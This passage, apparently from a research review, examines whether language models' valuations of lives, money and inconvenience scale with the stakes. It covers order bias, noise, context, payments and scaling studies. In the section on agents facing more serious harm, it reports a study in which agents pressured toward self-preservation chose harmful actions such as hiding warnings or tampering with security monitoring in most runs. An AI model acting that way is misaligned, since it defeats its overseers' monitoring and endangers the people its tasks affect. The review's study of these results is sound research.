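Averaging over both orders prevents a habit of answering "A" from favouring either outcome, but the habit can still flatten the curve. Suppose a model would follow a curve with a slope of 1, and both spreads are 1. The table shows how often it would choose the larger number of lives, averaged over both orders, under different kinds of order bias.

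| Effect of position on the answer | 10 times as many lives | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Decides 60% of answers, whatever the options | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| Adds 3 units of utility to whichever option is in the favoured position | 66% | 94% | 99.9% |

If an option's position decides a fixed share of the answers, the model looks insensitive to scope because its choices hardly change between a tenfold and a thousandfold difference, even though its underlying preference depends strongly on quantity. If position instead gives one option a fixed bonus, it hides modest differences in quantity, but a large enough difference outweighs it.

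Mazeika argues that order bias expresses indifference, and the commenter found the argument convincing. If it is right, the bias is close to a fixed bonus for the option in the favored position, which fits GPT-4o's choices between money and a car. Such a bonus could explain why a model seems not to distinguish 1,000 lives from 2,000, but it is unlikely to explain why a model treats very different numbers of lives alike.

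Averaging the two orders can also understate a preference. In the $30 example, both answers are consistent with a lead of about 2.7 units for the life over the money and a fixed bonus of about 3.3 for option B, but averaging the two probabilities first gives a lead of only 0.6. Experimenters should therefore report each order separately at every quantity. If the two orders agree once the numbers are far apart, position probably matters only when the options are nearly tied, but if they still disagree at a thousandfold difference, position is outweighing the numbers.

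### Noise that looks like a strange preference

The fitted utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000. At a slope of 0.29, the two sums should differ by only 0.08 on a scale about six units wide, so a very small error is enough to reverse their order.

Mazeika considered such swaps normal for noisy data. He recalled that utilities fitted to a sample of the pairs correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with utilities fitted to all of them. That is accurate enough to study the broad shape of a curve over many amounts, but an experimenter should ask the model to compare two neighbouring amounts directly before interpreting a dip between them.

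Noise can also come from the service that runs the model. When the commenter repeated the $30 prompt, GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave the money a probability of about 60 per cent and at other times gave the life about 90 per cent. It tended to stay near one result for several requests in a row. Mazeika's team had not noticed this switching and had obtained nearly identical exchange rates in repeated runs, but they recorded single answers rather than probabilities, which makes it hard to see.

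With both spreads at 1, a switch between these two states moves the fitted gap by about 2.2 units. At a slope of 1, multiplying the number of lives by nine would move it as much. An experimenter who sends all the prompts about 10 lives and then all the prompts about 1,000 could easily mistake a switch for a response to the stakes. Sending the prompts in random order would turn the effect of a switch into ordinary noise.

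### The same outcomes in five contexts

People rarely ask a chatbot which of two states of the world it prefers, so Trhlik and colleagues tested what happens when the choice is part of a task. They had five models choose between outcomes, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script, or with no writing task. The models could reason in a few hundred words before choosing.

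The 50 outcomes fell into six domains: money, human life, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events such as nuclear war. Each model compared every pair 20 times in each context, ten times in each order. The team then fitted a separate set of utilities for each context.

The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But about 61 per cent of the outcomes ranked significantly differently in at least two contexts, and the exchange rates changed much more than the ranking did. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest exchange rate across the five contexts by the smallest.

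| Model | Median ratio of largest to smallest rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 |

The headline figure of 2.47 is the average of these medians. The corresponding figure for rates between money and one human life was 1.89. Comparing the highest of five estimates with the lowest exaggerates the typical difference, since random error alone would push the ratio above 1. The typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

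These exchange rates also differ from the ones that Mazeika and colleagues calculated from logarithmic curves. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. This ratio can be read as a number of lives or dollars only if utility rises in proportion to quantity. The ratio also becomes unstable when an outcome is barely better or worse than no change. If the utility of receiving $1 rises from 0.1 to 0.2, every rate that uses it changes by a factor of two, although the model's values have barely changed. This instability probably explains some of the most extreme shifts, which on average exceeded a factor of 38 for one pair in twenty.

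The results for human life can't show a change in slope, because every outcome involved one death prevented or one year of healthy life. On a logarithmic curve, the utility of one life is the level b, which depended on the context. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

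The money outcomes ranged from $1 to $100 million, as gifts and as debts. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 between contexts. Claude's rankings varied the most, with a correlation of only 0.60 between its two most different contexts, because it ranked debts higher when writing a Reddit post. It may have been choosing what would make a better post, which would be another case of a model answering a different question from the one the experimenter intended.

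A ranking gives little information about the slope, however, because the gifts would keep the same order if their value rose half as steeply. Trhlik and colleagues have released their fitted utilities, so other researchers could fit a separate slope to the five gifts in each context. That would directly test whether context changes the response to quantity, at least for money.

Context seems to matter more than small changes of wording, but the evidence comes from another part of the study, in which the models compared countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing the instructions made a significant difference in 10 per cent of the tests, while changing the context did so in 37 per cent. The team didn't repeat the paraphrasing test with the 50 outcomes, so some of the movement in exchange rates could come from wording or noise. Reasoning also increased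 the effect of context. Qwen3 30B's median ratio was 2.33 when it reasoned before answering and 1.36 when it didn't.

The evidence from choices about lives therefore shows that wording and context shift the level of the answers, and that noise can make neighbouring amounts look misordered. It does not show whether wording and context also change the slope. The best evidence that presentation can change the slope is still that two models' exponents rose steeply when Marks and Vollberg put all the sums of money in one list. For a comparable test with lives, researchers could ask models about 10, 1,000 and 100,000 people, once as news and once as a decision about whom to treat, and fit a slope to each set of answers.

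## Whether larger stakes change what models decide and do

A model can rank 1,000 lives above 10 in every forced choice and still ignore the difference when it makes a decision for a user or works on a task. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) tested everyday decisions by asking six models from 2024 or early 2025 to act as a personal assistant and accept or refuse money in return for inconveniencing the user.

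### The price of an inconvenience

In the experiment's four scenarios, the user could wait longer for an appointment, walk to one that had moved, wait longer for a food delivery with nothing to eat at home, or take an electric shock in a social science experiment. Cedro and colleagues varied the minutes, the kilometres and the strength of the shock, which they stated as a percentage of the most the user would tolerate. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No".

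To find a model's price for an hour's wait, they offered it 100 payments between €0.10 and €1,000, each about 10 per cent larger than the last, and repeated each offer five times. They then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the answers. If Y is the payment, one way to write the curve is:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + d ln Y))

The price is the payment Y that the model accepts half the time. At that payment, c + d ln Y = 0, so the price is e^(−c/d). The table gives prices in euros.

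| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | 60-minute wait for food | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.64 | 4.19 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.03 | 5.93 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 22.25 | 23.18 | 148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.84 | Under 0.10 | Over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 8.57 | 52.47 | 4.77 |

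Each of these prices is for a single amount of inconvenience, but Cedro and colleagues also report that Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. Llama's price therefore hardly changed when the wait became five times as long, an elasticity of about 0.03. Gemini's price rose from €0.20 to at most about €1, so its elasticity could be as high as 1.

Gemini may therefore have responded in proportion to the length of the wait while valuing the user's time at only about 20 cents an hour. Llama's hourly rate fell from 96 cents to about 20 cents. That drop is hard to defend, because most people would mind the fifth hour in a waiting room at least as much as the first.

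For pain, the amount the models accepted was closer to a step function. Llama and DeepSeek accepted about €1 for any shock below roughly 67 per cent of the user's tolerance, whether mild or fairly severe.

The language of the prompt could matter much more than the size of the inconvenience. When Cedro and colleagues wrote the scenario in French, Llama's price for waiting an hour rose from €0.96 to €6.14, and in Chinese it refused even €1,000.

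### Refusing €1,000 and refusing free money

Mixtral turned down €1,000 for a 10 km walk, although its price for 5 km was €2.84. Taken at face value, doubling the distance multiplied the price by more than 350, an elasticity above 8. An assistant might reasonably refuse a long walk for a user whose health is unknown to it, but then it should refuse that distance at any price.

Mixtral's refusal of €1,000 might also have a less interesting explanation. Some models, including Mixtral, tended to reject payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting slightly smaller or larger ones. The prompt stated euros and cents separately, so an offer of €10 would have read "10 euros and 0 cents", and this odd wording may have affected their answers. Mixtral's refusal of the painful shocks is better evidence of a rule against hurting the user, because it turned down the whole range of payments for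 a shock at 50 per cent of tolerance.

We would also expect the price to approach zero as the wait gets shorter, and an assistant should accept any payment for waiting zero minutes. But every model undervalued or rejected free money in at least one scenario, in some cases even €1,000. When Cedro and colleagues asked why, a typical answer was that the offer was "suspicious".

People also turn down free money when they suspect a hidden cost, so the models may have learned this habit from human writing. It could also be sensible caution about a strange offer. Either way, the zero point is a poor baseline for a response curve, because the model may be judging whether the offer is fraudulent.

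Asking the models to reason first removed this problem in GPT-4o and DeepSeek and reduced it in Llama, Mixtral and Claude. It also made the models less likely to reject round sums. But reasoning didn't make them more protective of the user's time. Mixtral's price for an hour's wait fell from €7.95 to €0.55. The models' answers also became noisier around the point where they switched from refusing to accepting.

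### Choosing on price alone

Llama's choices barely depended on the length of a wait, but a newer model's choices depended only on money. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between pairs of hotel rooms for a user. The rooms cost from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night and differed in features such as the view, access to a club with free breakfast, and whether the booking was refundable.

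Reusens and colleagues estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar affected the choices. Dividing a feature's effect by a dollar's effect gives the model's willingness to pay for that feature. With no information about the user, Gemini would pay about HK$849 more for club access and HK$439 more for a refundable booking, so it was weighing the price difference against what the extra money bought.

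This stopped when the prompt described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Gemini then chose the cheaper room every time, whether it saved HK$400 or HK$1,600 and however much comfort the student gave up, so willingness to pay no longer had any meaning. The other two models chose the cheaper room in more than 95 per cent of cases.

This is partly because the prompt asked for the most budget-friendly travel possible. But even a poor student might pay a little more for a booking she can cancel, since she would lose much more if she had to forfeit the full price.

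Describing the user differently reversed the pattern. When the user was on a business trip paid for by an employer, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night. No choice in the experiment involved a price difference of more than HK$1,600, so this figure mainly shows that price barely affected Gemini's choices. When the prompt also included three earlier choices of the more expensive room, Gemini began to prefer higher prices.

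These results show that whether the size of a price difference matters at all can depend on the user's description. They can't show whether each extra dollar matters less as the saving grows, because the statistical model treats a saving of HK$800 as exactly twice as important as one of HK$400.

### Offering lives as a reward

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the outcomes their seven models preferred in forced choices affect how well the models work. The number saved ranged from 1 to 1,000 for religious groups. For species and nationalities, rescues of 60 had the highest utilities.

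The models almost always ranked a larger rescue above a smaller one of the same kind. The average rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility was 0.9998, where 1 means identical rankings. The next table shows how much utility the larger numbers added.

| Model | Larger rescue | Smaller rescue | Utility added | Per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,000 Christians (2.49) | 1 Christian (−2.57) | 5.06 | 1.69 |
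| GLM-5.1 | 1,000 Buddhists (2.06) | 1 Buddhist (−2.18) | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 60 humans (2.69) | 1 human (2.17) | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 60 humans (2.71) | 1 human (2.15) | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 60 cockroaches (−1.94) | 1 cockroach (−2.49) | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The first two rows aren't comparable with the others, because Zhou and Ackerman fitted religions and species separately, and the same model could have a different scale in each. The average of each set is zero, so a negative value is below average and doesn't mean that the model would rather let someone die.

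Within the species set, the kind of creature mattered far more than the number saved. For Qwen3.6 Plus, saving a human instead of a cockroach added 4.64 units, about eight times as much as saving 60 humans instead of one. Saving 60 instead of one added almost the same amount for cockroaches as for humans, as we would expect if one slope applied to every species.

Zhou and Ackerman then used these outcomes as prizes. The models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used one outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. Three other models, which did not see the prizes, judged which entry was better.

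| Difference between the two prompts | Entry | Win rate, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a less preferred one | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without strong encouragement to do well | With encouragement | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no stated outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no clear difference to the quality of the models' work. The confidence interval for their win rate ran from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A larger utility gap between the two outcomes didn't improve the work either. The prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated prize.

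The result was similar in a programming test outside these four tasks. The models solved 57.7 per cent of problems when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5 per cent when offered a less preferred one and 57.3 per cent when offered none.

### Why a larger prize might not improve the work

The simplest interpretation is that the models don't care about the outcomes they rank highly. Zhou and Ackerman favour a similar view and conclude that forced choices don't reveal "desires" of the kind that motivate animals. A model can learn that saving 1,000 people is the better answer without that knowledge affecting how it writes an essay.

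A model might also be doing its best whatever the prize, but encouragement improved the judged quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, which counts against this. Encouragement may have changed the style more than the effort, because it also made the essays about 17 words longer and increased their use of rare words, and the judges tended to prefer both. Still, the models could clearly produce work that the judges liked better, and the prizes didn't lead them to do so.

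Disbelief is harder to rule out, since a model has little reason to think that a sponsor will save 1,000 lives in return for a good translation. Models don't ignore all such promises, because their work got worse when winning would supposedly fund something harmful. But a model could have learned to be reluctant around harmful content without believing that the sponsor exists. An experimenter could ask each model how likely the sponsor is to pay and check whether the prizes improve its work more when the answer is high.

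The prompt may also have weakened the prizes' effect, because it instructed the models to focus solely on the topic and not to mention the competition or the sponsor. A model that followed this instruction closely might have ignored the prize, as a professional writer would.

The result is also weaker evidence about scope than it first appears. Suppose effort e gives the model a probability p(e) of winning a prize worth V, and costs it c(e). It would choose the effort that makes this as large as possible:

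p(e) × V − c(e)

If trying harder involves no tradeoff, the best choice is to try as hard as possible whether V is one life or 1,000. A model that valued lives in strict proportion to their number would then write equally well for both prizes, and better than for no prize. The models didn't show this pattern, so the lack of a tradeoff alone can't explain the result. To measure sensitivity to the number of lives, an experiment would need to introduce a tradeoff, for example by having the model divide a limited budget among tasks.

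### Agents facing more serious harm

Stakes can also change how willing a model is to break rules. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, in simulated jobs in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance. Each scenario pressured the model either to keep itself running or to serve someone's interests. The model could choose from three acceptable actions and three harmful ones, such as hiding a warning or tampering with security monitoring.

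A follow-up experiment compared three levels of severity for the consequences: minor fines, financial setbacks or delays, and deaths or major losses. The agents ended with a harmful action in 88.2 per cent of runs at the lowest level and 70.3 per cent at the highest. They became more careful as the stakes rose, but still usually broke the rules at the highest level.

Other changes to the scenario had larger effects. When the simulated environment firmly rejected harmful actions instead of giving minor warnings, the rate fell from 98.7 to 64.1 per cent. Telling the agents to follow a utilitarian ethic, which judges actions by their overall benefit, raised the rate from 70.3 to 98.7 per cent.

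The effect of severity is also hard to interpret because serious consequences can give an agent reasons both to follow a safety rule and to break it. If a patient might die, breaking the rule is more dangerous, but so is failing to finish the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents take more liberties when they expect a violation to have minor consequences. To test this, researchers could separately vary the harm from breaking the rule and the harm from failing at the task.

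Models responded to stakes much more strongly when they had to assign work. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work in human-AI task allocation*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had 21 models assign projects to either a human or an AI worker. The researchers told the models how accurate each worker would be, how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, and whether the stakes were low, medium or high. A separate group of 600 people made the same kinds of choices.

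The main measure was how many points of enjoyment it took to outweigh one point of accuracy. For people, it rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high. Suppose the AI is 10 points more accurate and the human would enjoy the project 40 points more than usual. On these figures, people would tend to choose the human at low stakes, where about 30 points of enjoyment outweigh the AI's accuracy advantage, and the AI at high stakes, where it takes about 61.

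All 21 models also gave accuracy more weight as the stakes rose, and 20 of them changed more than people did. The median increase between low and high stakes was 18.1 points of enjoyment for the models and 3.2 for people. At high stakes, 11 models had a rate above 20, so they would choose accuracy in every conflict the experiment could present. The models therefore overreacted by human standards, even though each choice came in its own prompt.

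This seems to contradict the flat ratings that models give to separate amounts of money, but the label "high stakes" supplies a judgment of seriousness that a model would otherwise have to infer from a figure such as "10,000 deaths". The strong encouragement in Zhou and Ackerman's competition also made the importance of the result explicit, and it worked far better than the promise of saving lives. Models may therefore be able to adjust their behavior when something is important but fail to infer its importance from a number. Researchers could check this by replacing the three labels with the number of people a mistake would harm.

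Collins and colleagues could measure how much ten of the models reasoned. Nine reasoned less at high stakes than at low stakes, and only Gemini 4 reasoned more. This doesn't necessarily mean the nine were careless, because all ten reasoned more when accuracy and enjoyment favoured different workers, and that conflict is easier to settle at high stakes, where accuracy clearly comes first.

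## Whether larger and newer models respond more proportionally

Larger models could improve by reading numbers more accurately, choosing more consistently, or valuing outcomes more nearly in proportion to the quantity at stake. A model could improve in the first two ways without improving in the third. For example, a model that reads "10,000 people" correctly and always prefers to save more people could still place almost no value on the ten-thousandth life.

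Larger models seem to read numbers better. For example, GPT-4.1 compared numbers in mixed notation far more accurately than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. There is also good evidence that consistency improves with capability, but very little evidence that responses become more proportional to the stakes.

### Fewer contradictions

Mazeika and colleagues tested consistency by looking for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random would have a circular preference a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

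More capable models also had clearer preferences, and their utilities predicted more of their choices. They came closer to following expected utility, even when the prompt didn't state the probabilities. For example, the utility they assigned to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

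Most of these trends are measured against models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so they don't isolate the effect of size. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Grok 2, and were roughly two to three years old by late 2026. Smaller models have since become much more consistent. In forced-choice tests that Zhou and Ackerman ran in 2026, fitted utilities predicted 93.6 per cent of the held-out choices of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and 93.4 per cent for the much larger DeepSeek V3.2.

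A model can do well on all of these measures without valuing lives in proportion to their number. It avoids circular preferences if it always ranks saving 1,000 lives above saving 100, and 100 above 10, even if it values the three outcomes almost equally. It can also maximize expected utility perfectly when its utility is logarithmic in the number of lives saved, in which case an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000 people is worth the same as saving 100 for certain.

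### Why a larger model could become more logarithmic

Greater consistency can even make a model's choices less proportional. Suppose three models value saving N people at ln N and differ only in the random spread in their utilities. The table shows how often each model would make each of two choices.

| Spread of each utility | Saves 1,000 people instead of 100 | Takes an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000 over saving 200 for certain |
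|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 69% | 44% |
| 1 | 95% | 31% |
| 0.33 | Almost 100% | 7% |

As the spread falls, the model chooses the larger number more often. But it also turns down the gamble more reliably, even though a model that valued lives in proportion to their number would favour it. The noisiest model takes the gamble most often only because its choices are closer to random.

Mazeika and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. They compared two formulas for how money loses value with delay. Exponential discounting reduces the value by the same percentage each month, while hyperbolic discounting reduces it quickly at first and then more slowly. Economists usually treat the exponential formula as the rational standard, because a hyperbolic discounter may abandon a plan as the payment dates approach.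 The hyperbolic formula fitted more capable models better than less capable ones, while the exponential formula fitted them worse. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so the choices of more capable models were more regular and closer to the human pattern. However, the main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues think may come from overlapping training data. If that data favours a flattening value curve, larger models could learn the curve more accurately and agree on it more closely. But the published logarithmic fit covers only GPT-4o, so it can't show whether the slope changes with size.

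Newer experiments with money suggest that greater capability can make models respond less proportionally. In gambles run by Mikaelson and colleagues, only the more capable models became more cautious as the sums grew.

### Closer agreement with people

The largest study of model size and moral judgement is *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), which tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Its scenarios came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. About 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so those were at least nine months old by late 2026.

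The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' age, social status and species, and whether there were more or fewer of them. For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much it changed the probability of sparing someone. The nine results for a model were then compared with those for people, using the formula:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's result for a factor, h is the human result, and D is the overall distance between the model and people. This distance fell with the number of parameters, S, according to the rule:

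D ∝ S^−0.10

A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21 per cent, and a thousandfold increase halved it. Model size explained about half the variation in distance. The sizes of commercial models were estimates, because their developers don't publish them.

Extended reasoning also brought models, especially small ones, closer to people. According to the fitted equation, it reduced the distance by about 30 per cent at 1 billion parameters and 9 per cent at 100 billion, but had no benefit at 1 trillion. Release date made no difference once the analysis accounted for size, but the dates covered a narrow range, so this is weak evidence about newer models.

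The exponent of −0.10 concerns the size of the model, not the size of the stakes, so it isn't a magnitude exponent. A model that gave more weight to the number of lives could get a worse score. Suppose a larger group raises the probability of being spared by 0.5 in people's choices and by 0.9 in a model's, and they agree on everything else. The distance is 0.4, and the model could reduce it to zero by giving less weight to the number of lives. Since people often neglect scope, closer agreement with them needn't mean more proportional answers.

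The number of characters is also only one of the nine factors, and the analysis treats it as "more" or "fewer", so the result doesn't show how responses change as the number grows. Takemoto has released the separate results for each factor, which would at least show whether larger models give more weight to the number of characters.

Some larger models react more strongly to added consequences than people do, as the commercial models did in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. In the same tests, the reactions of three small Llama models from 2023 and 2024 correlated slightly negatively with people's. Larger models may therefore be more sensitive to consequences without responding in proportion to them.

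A more sophisticated explanation is not a reliable sign that a model responds proportionally. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored the explanations of 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a six-stage scale of moral reasoning. Scores rose moderately with model size, but every model averaged between 5 and 6, and the 8-billion-parameter Ministral scored higher than a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These models were about one to two years old by late 2026.

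### When a small model rates everything alike

A small model's ratings may stay flat as the stakes rise because it rates almost everything similarly. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 44 models from early 2025 or before read replies to real users' questions and rate how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. They used the ratings to score each model on ten values, including benevolence, security and power. Within a model family, the smaller models scored similarly on all ten values, while the larger ones showed clear preferences.

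The method may have contributed to the small models' flat scores. Han and colleagues averaged scores across six versions of each question, three of which listed the answers in reverse order. A model that always chose the first answer would therefore average 3.5 on the six-point scale, whatever the question.

A model that rates benevolence and power alike may also rate 10 deaths and 10,000 deaths alike, for the same reason. Before interpreting a small model's flat curve, an experimenter should check that the model rates a death very differently from a broken window. A larger model could pass this check and still have a flat curve for deaths.

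### Votes on cleaner water

The most direct comparison of older and newer models uses the same type of survey as the waterfowl study. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published questionnaire about water quality in three US river basins. Each model advised a four-person household on whether to vote for a policy that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. They ran every question ten times.

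The first test was whether support fell as the tax rose. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time in the first round, even at $3,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 per cent of the time at that price. Their larger counterparts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, responded to the price when the improvement was in a distant watershed, but voted yes at almost any price when it was in the household's own watershed. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, showed a clear fall in support for both watersheds as the price rose. At $3,000, Sonnet 5 never voted yes and Terra did so 8 per cent of the time.

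By late 2026, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were more than two years old, and the two Claude 4.5 models were about a year old. Sonnet 5 and Terra came out in 2026, but their developers had already released newer models.

The older models may have been able to judge the policy's value even though their votes were flat. When Alexander and Kling asked for the maximum worthwhile tax instead, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Its constant "yes" could come from a habit of agreeing or from "No" being listed first, an effect the team couldn't rule out because they didn't reverse the order.

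The survey also varied the area that would benefit. The full region contained the household's own watershed and was about 25 times as large. The table shows the highest annual tax that the fitted curves imply the household should accept. The last column gives the elasticity with respect to area, assuming the region is exactly 25 times as large.

| Respondent and improvement | Own watershed | Full region | Elasticity |
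|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, one level better everywhere | $1,155 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| Terra, one level better everywhere | $1,623 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| People, one level better everywhere | $316 | $300 | −0.02 |
| Sonnet 5, worst areas raised to Level 3 | $1,220 | $1,058 | −0.04 |
| Terra, worst areas raised to Level 3 | $1,184 | $1,747 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o, worst areas raised to Level 3 | $2,945 | $2,657 | −0.03 |
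| People, worst areas raised to Level 3 | $217 | $207 | −0.01 |

The two newest models passed the team's main test, which required only that a model value the full region at least as much as the watershed within it. Sonnet 5 gave the region a lower value, but the difference was within the margin of error. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed in five of eight comparisons. The newest models' elasticities are still close to zero, so their responses are far from proportional even though they passed.

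Some flattening is reasonable because a household benefits more from nearby rivers, but distance doesn't fully explain these figures. Sonnet 5 valued a one-level improvement in a single distant watershed at $462. Extending the same improvement from the household's watershed to the full region added only about $308, even though the extra area was about 24 times the size of that distant watershed. The household's budget doesn't explain the small increase either, because Sonnet 5 accepted a tax of up to $1,808 for a different local policy.

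The estimated increase has a standard error of about $150. The team also asked about the second area a week after the first, and the model served as "Sonnet 5" could have changed in between. Neither this uncertainty nor a change of model could plausibly explain why the increase was not proportional.

The newest models responded much more strongly to income. A 1 per cent increase in income raised the tax they would accept by 1.0 to 2.2 per cent, while studies of people usually find an increase well below 1 per cent. Alexander and Kling suggest that a model could pass their tests by taking a fixed share of income and reducing it for distance. This rule would produce votes that look sensible but hardly respond to the size of the area.

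### Sizes and reasoning within one family

Comparing models from the same family removes some differences in design and training. Marks and Vollberg's money ratings don't allow this comparison because their three OpenAI models come from different generations. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) comes closer, testing several sizes of GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and off. That model dates from earlier in 2026, and OpenAI has since replaced it. The main measure was strict monotonicity, which requires preferences to keep moving in one direction as some feature of the question increases.

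| GPT-5.4 version | Reasoning | Strictly monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Off | 41.3% |
| Nano | On | 58.2% |
| Standard | On | 58.6% |
| Mini | On | 74.3% |

Reasoning improved the order of preferences more than size did. Nano with reasoning did better than the standard model without it, and Mini did better than the standard model when both reasoned. The benefit also depended on the topic. For Mini, reasoning raised the score from 58 to 86 per cent on global politics, but only from 29 to 36 per cent on personal freedom.

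A test for strict monotonicity doesn't measure proportionality. Ratings of 50, 51 and 52 for 10, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths would pass, although they are almost flat. Reasoning can also raise or lower answers without making them more proportional. When Alexander and Kling let Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o reason before naming a maximum tax, the models' answers rose by factors of 2.8 and 2.3, but this doesn't show that the answers depended more on the area.

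Model size may have no consistent effect on some moral judgements. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no systematic relationship between size and answers within the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families. Most of these models were one to two years old by late 2026.

Searches of the preprint archive arXiv for work on scope neglect, numbers of lives, willingness to pay and logarithmic utility found no experiment that fits response curves over several orders of magnitude to different sizes of one model. Researchers could run one with existing models, such as the seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on Mazeika and colleagues' list, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, although a current family would be more informative.

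Each model would recommend a relief budget for 10, 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million famine victims, with one number per prompt and reasoning both on and off. The prompt would state that the cost per person is constant and that the funder can afford to help everyone, so the budget should rise in proportion to the number of victims. Each model would also calculate how many times larger each number is than the last, and choose between guaranteed and risky rescues. If larger models gave the correct ratios and their budgets also rose more steeply, trouble with numbers would be a plausible cause of the smaller models' flat budgets. If the ratios became accurate but the budgets stayed flat, the larger models would have learned to compare the numbers but not to use the comparison when setting budgets.
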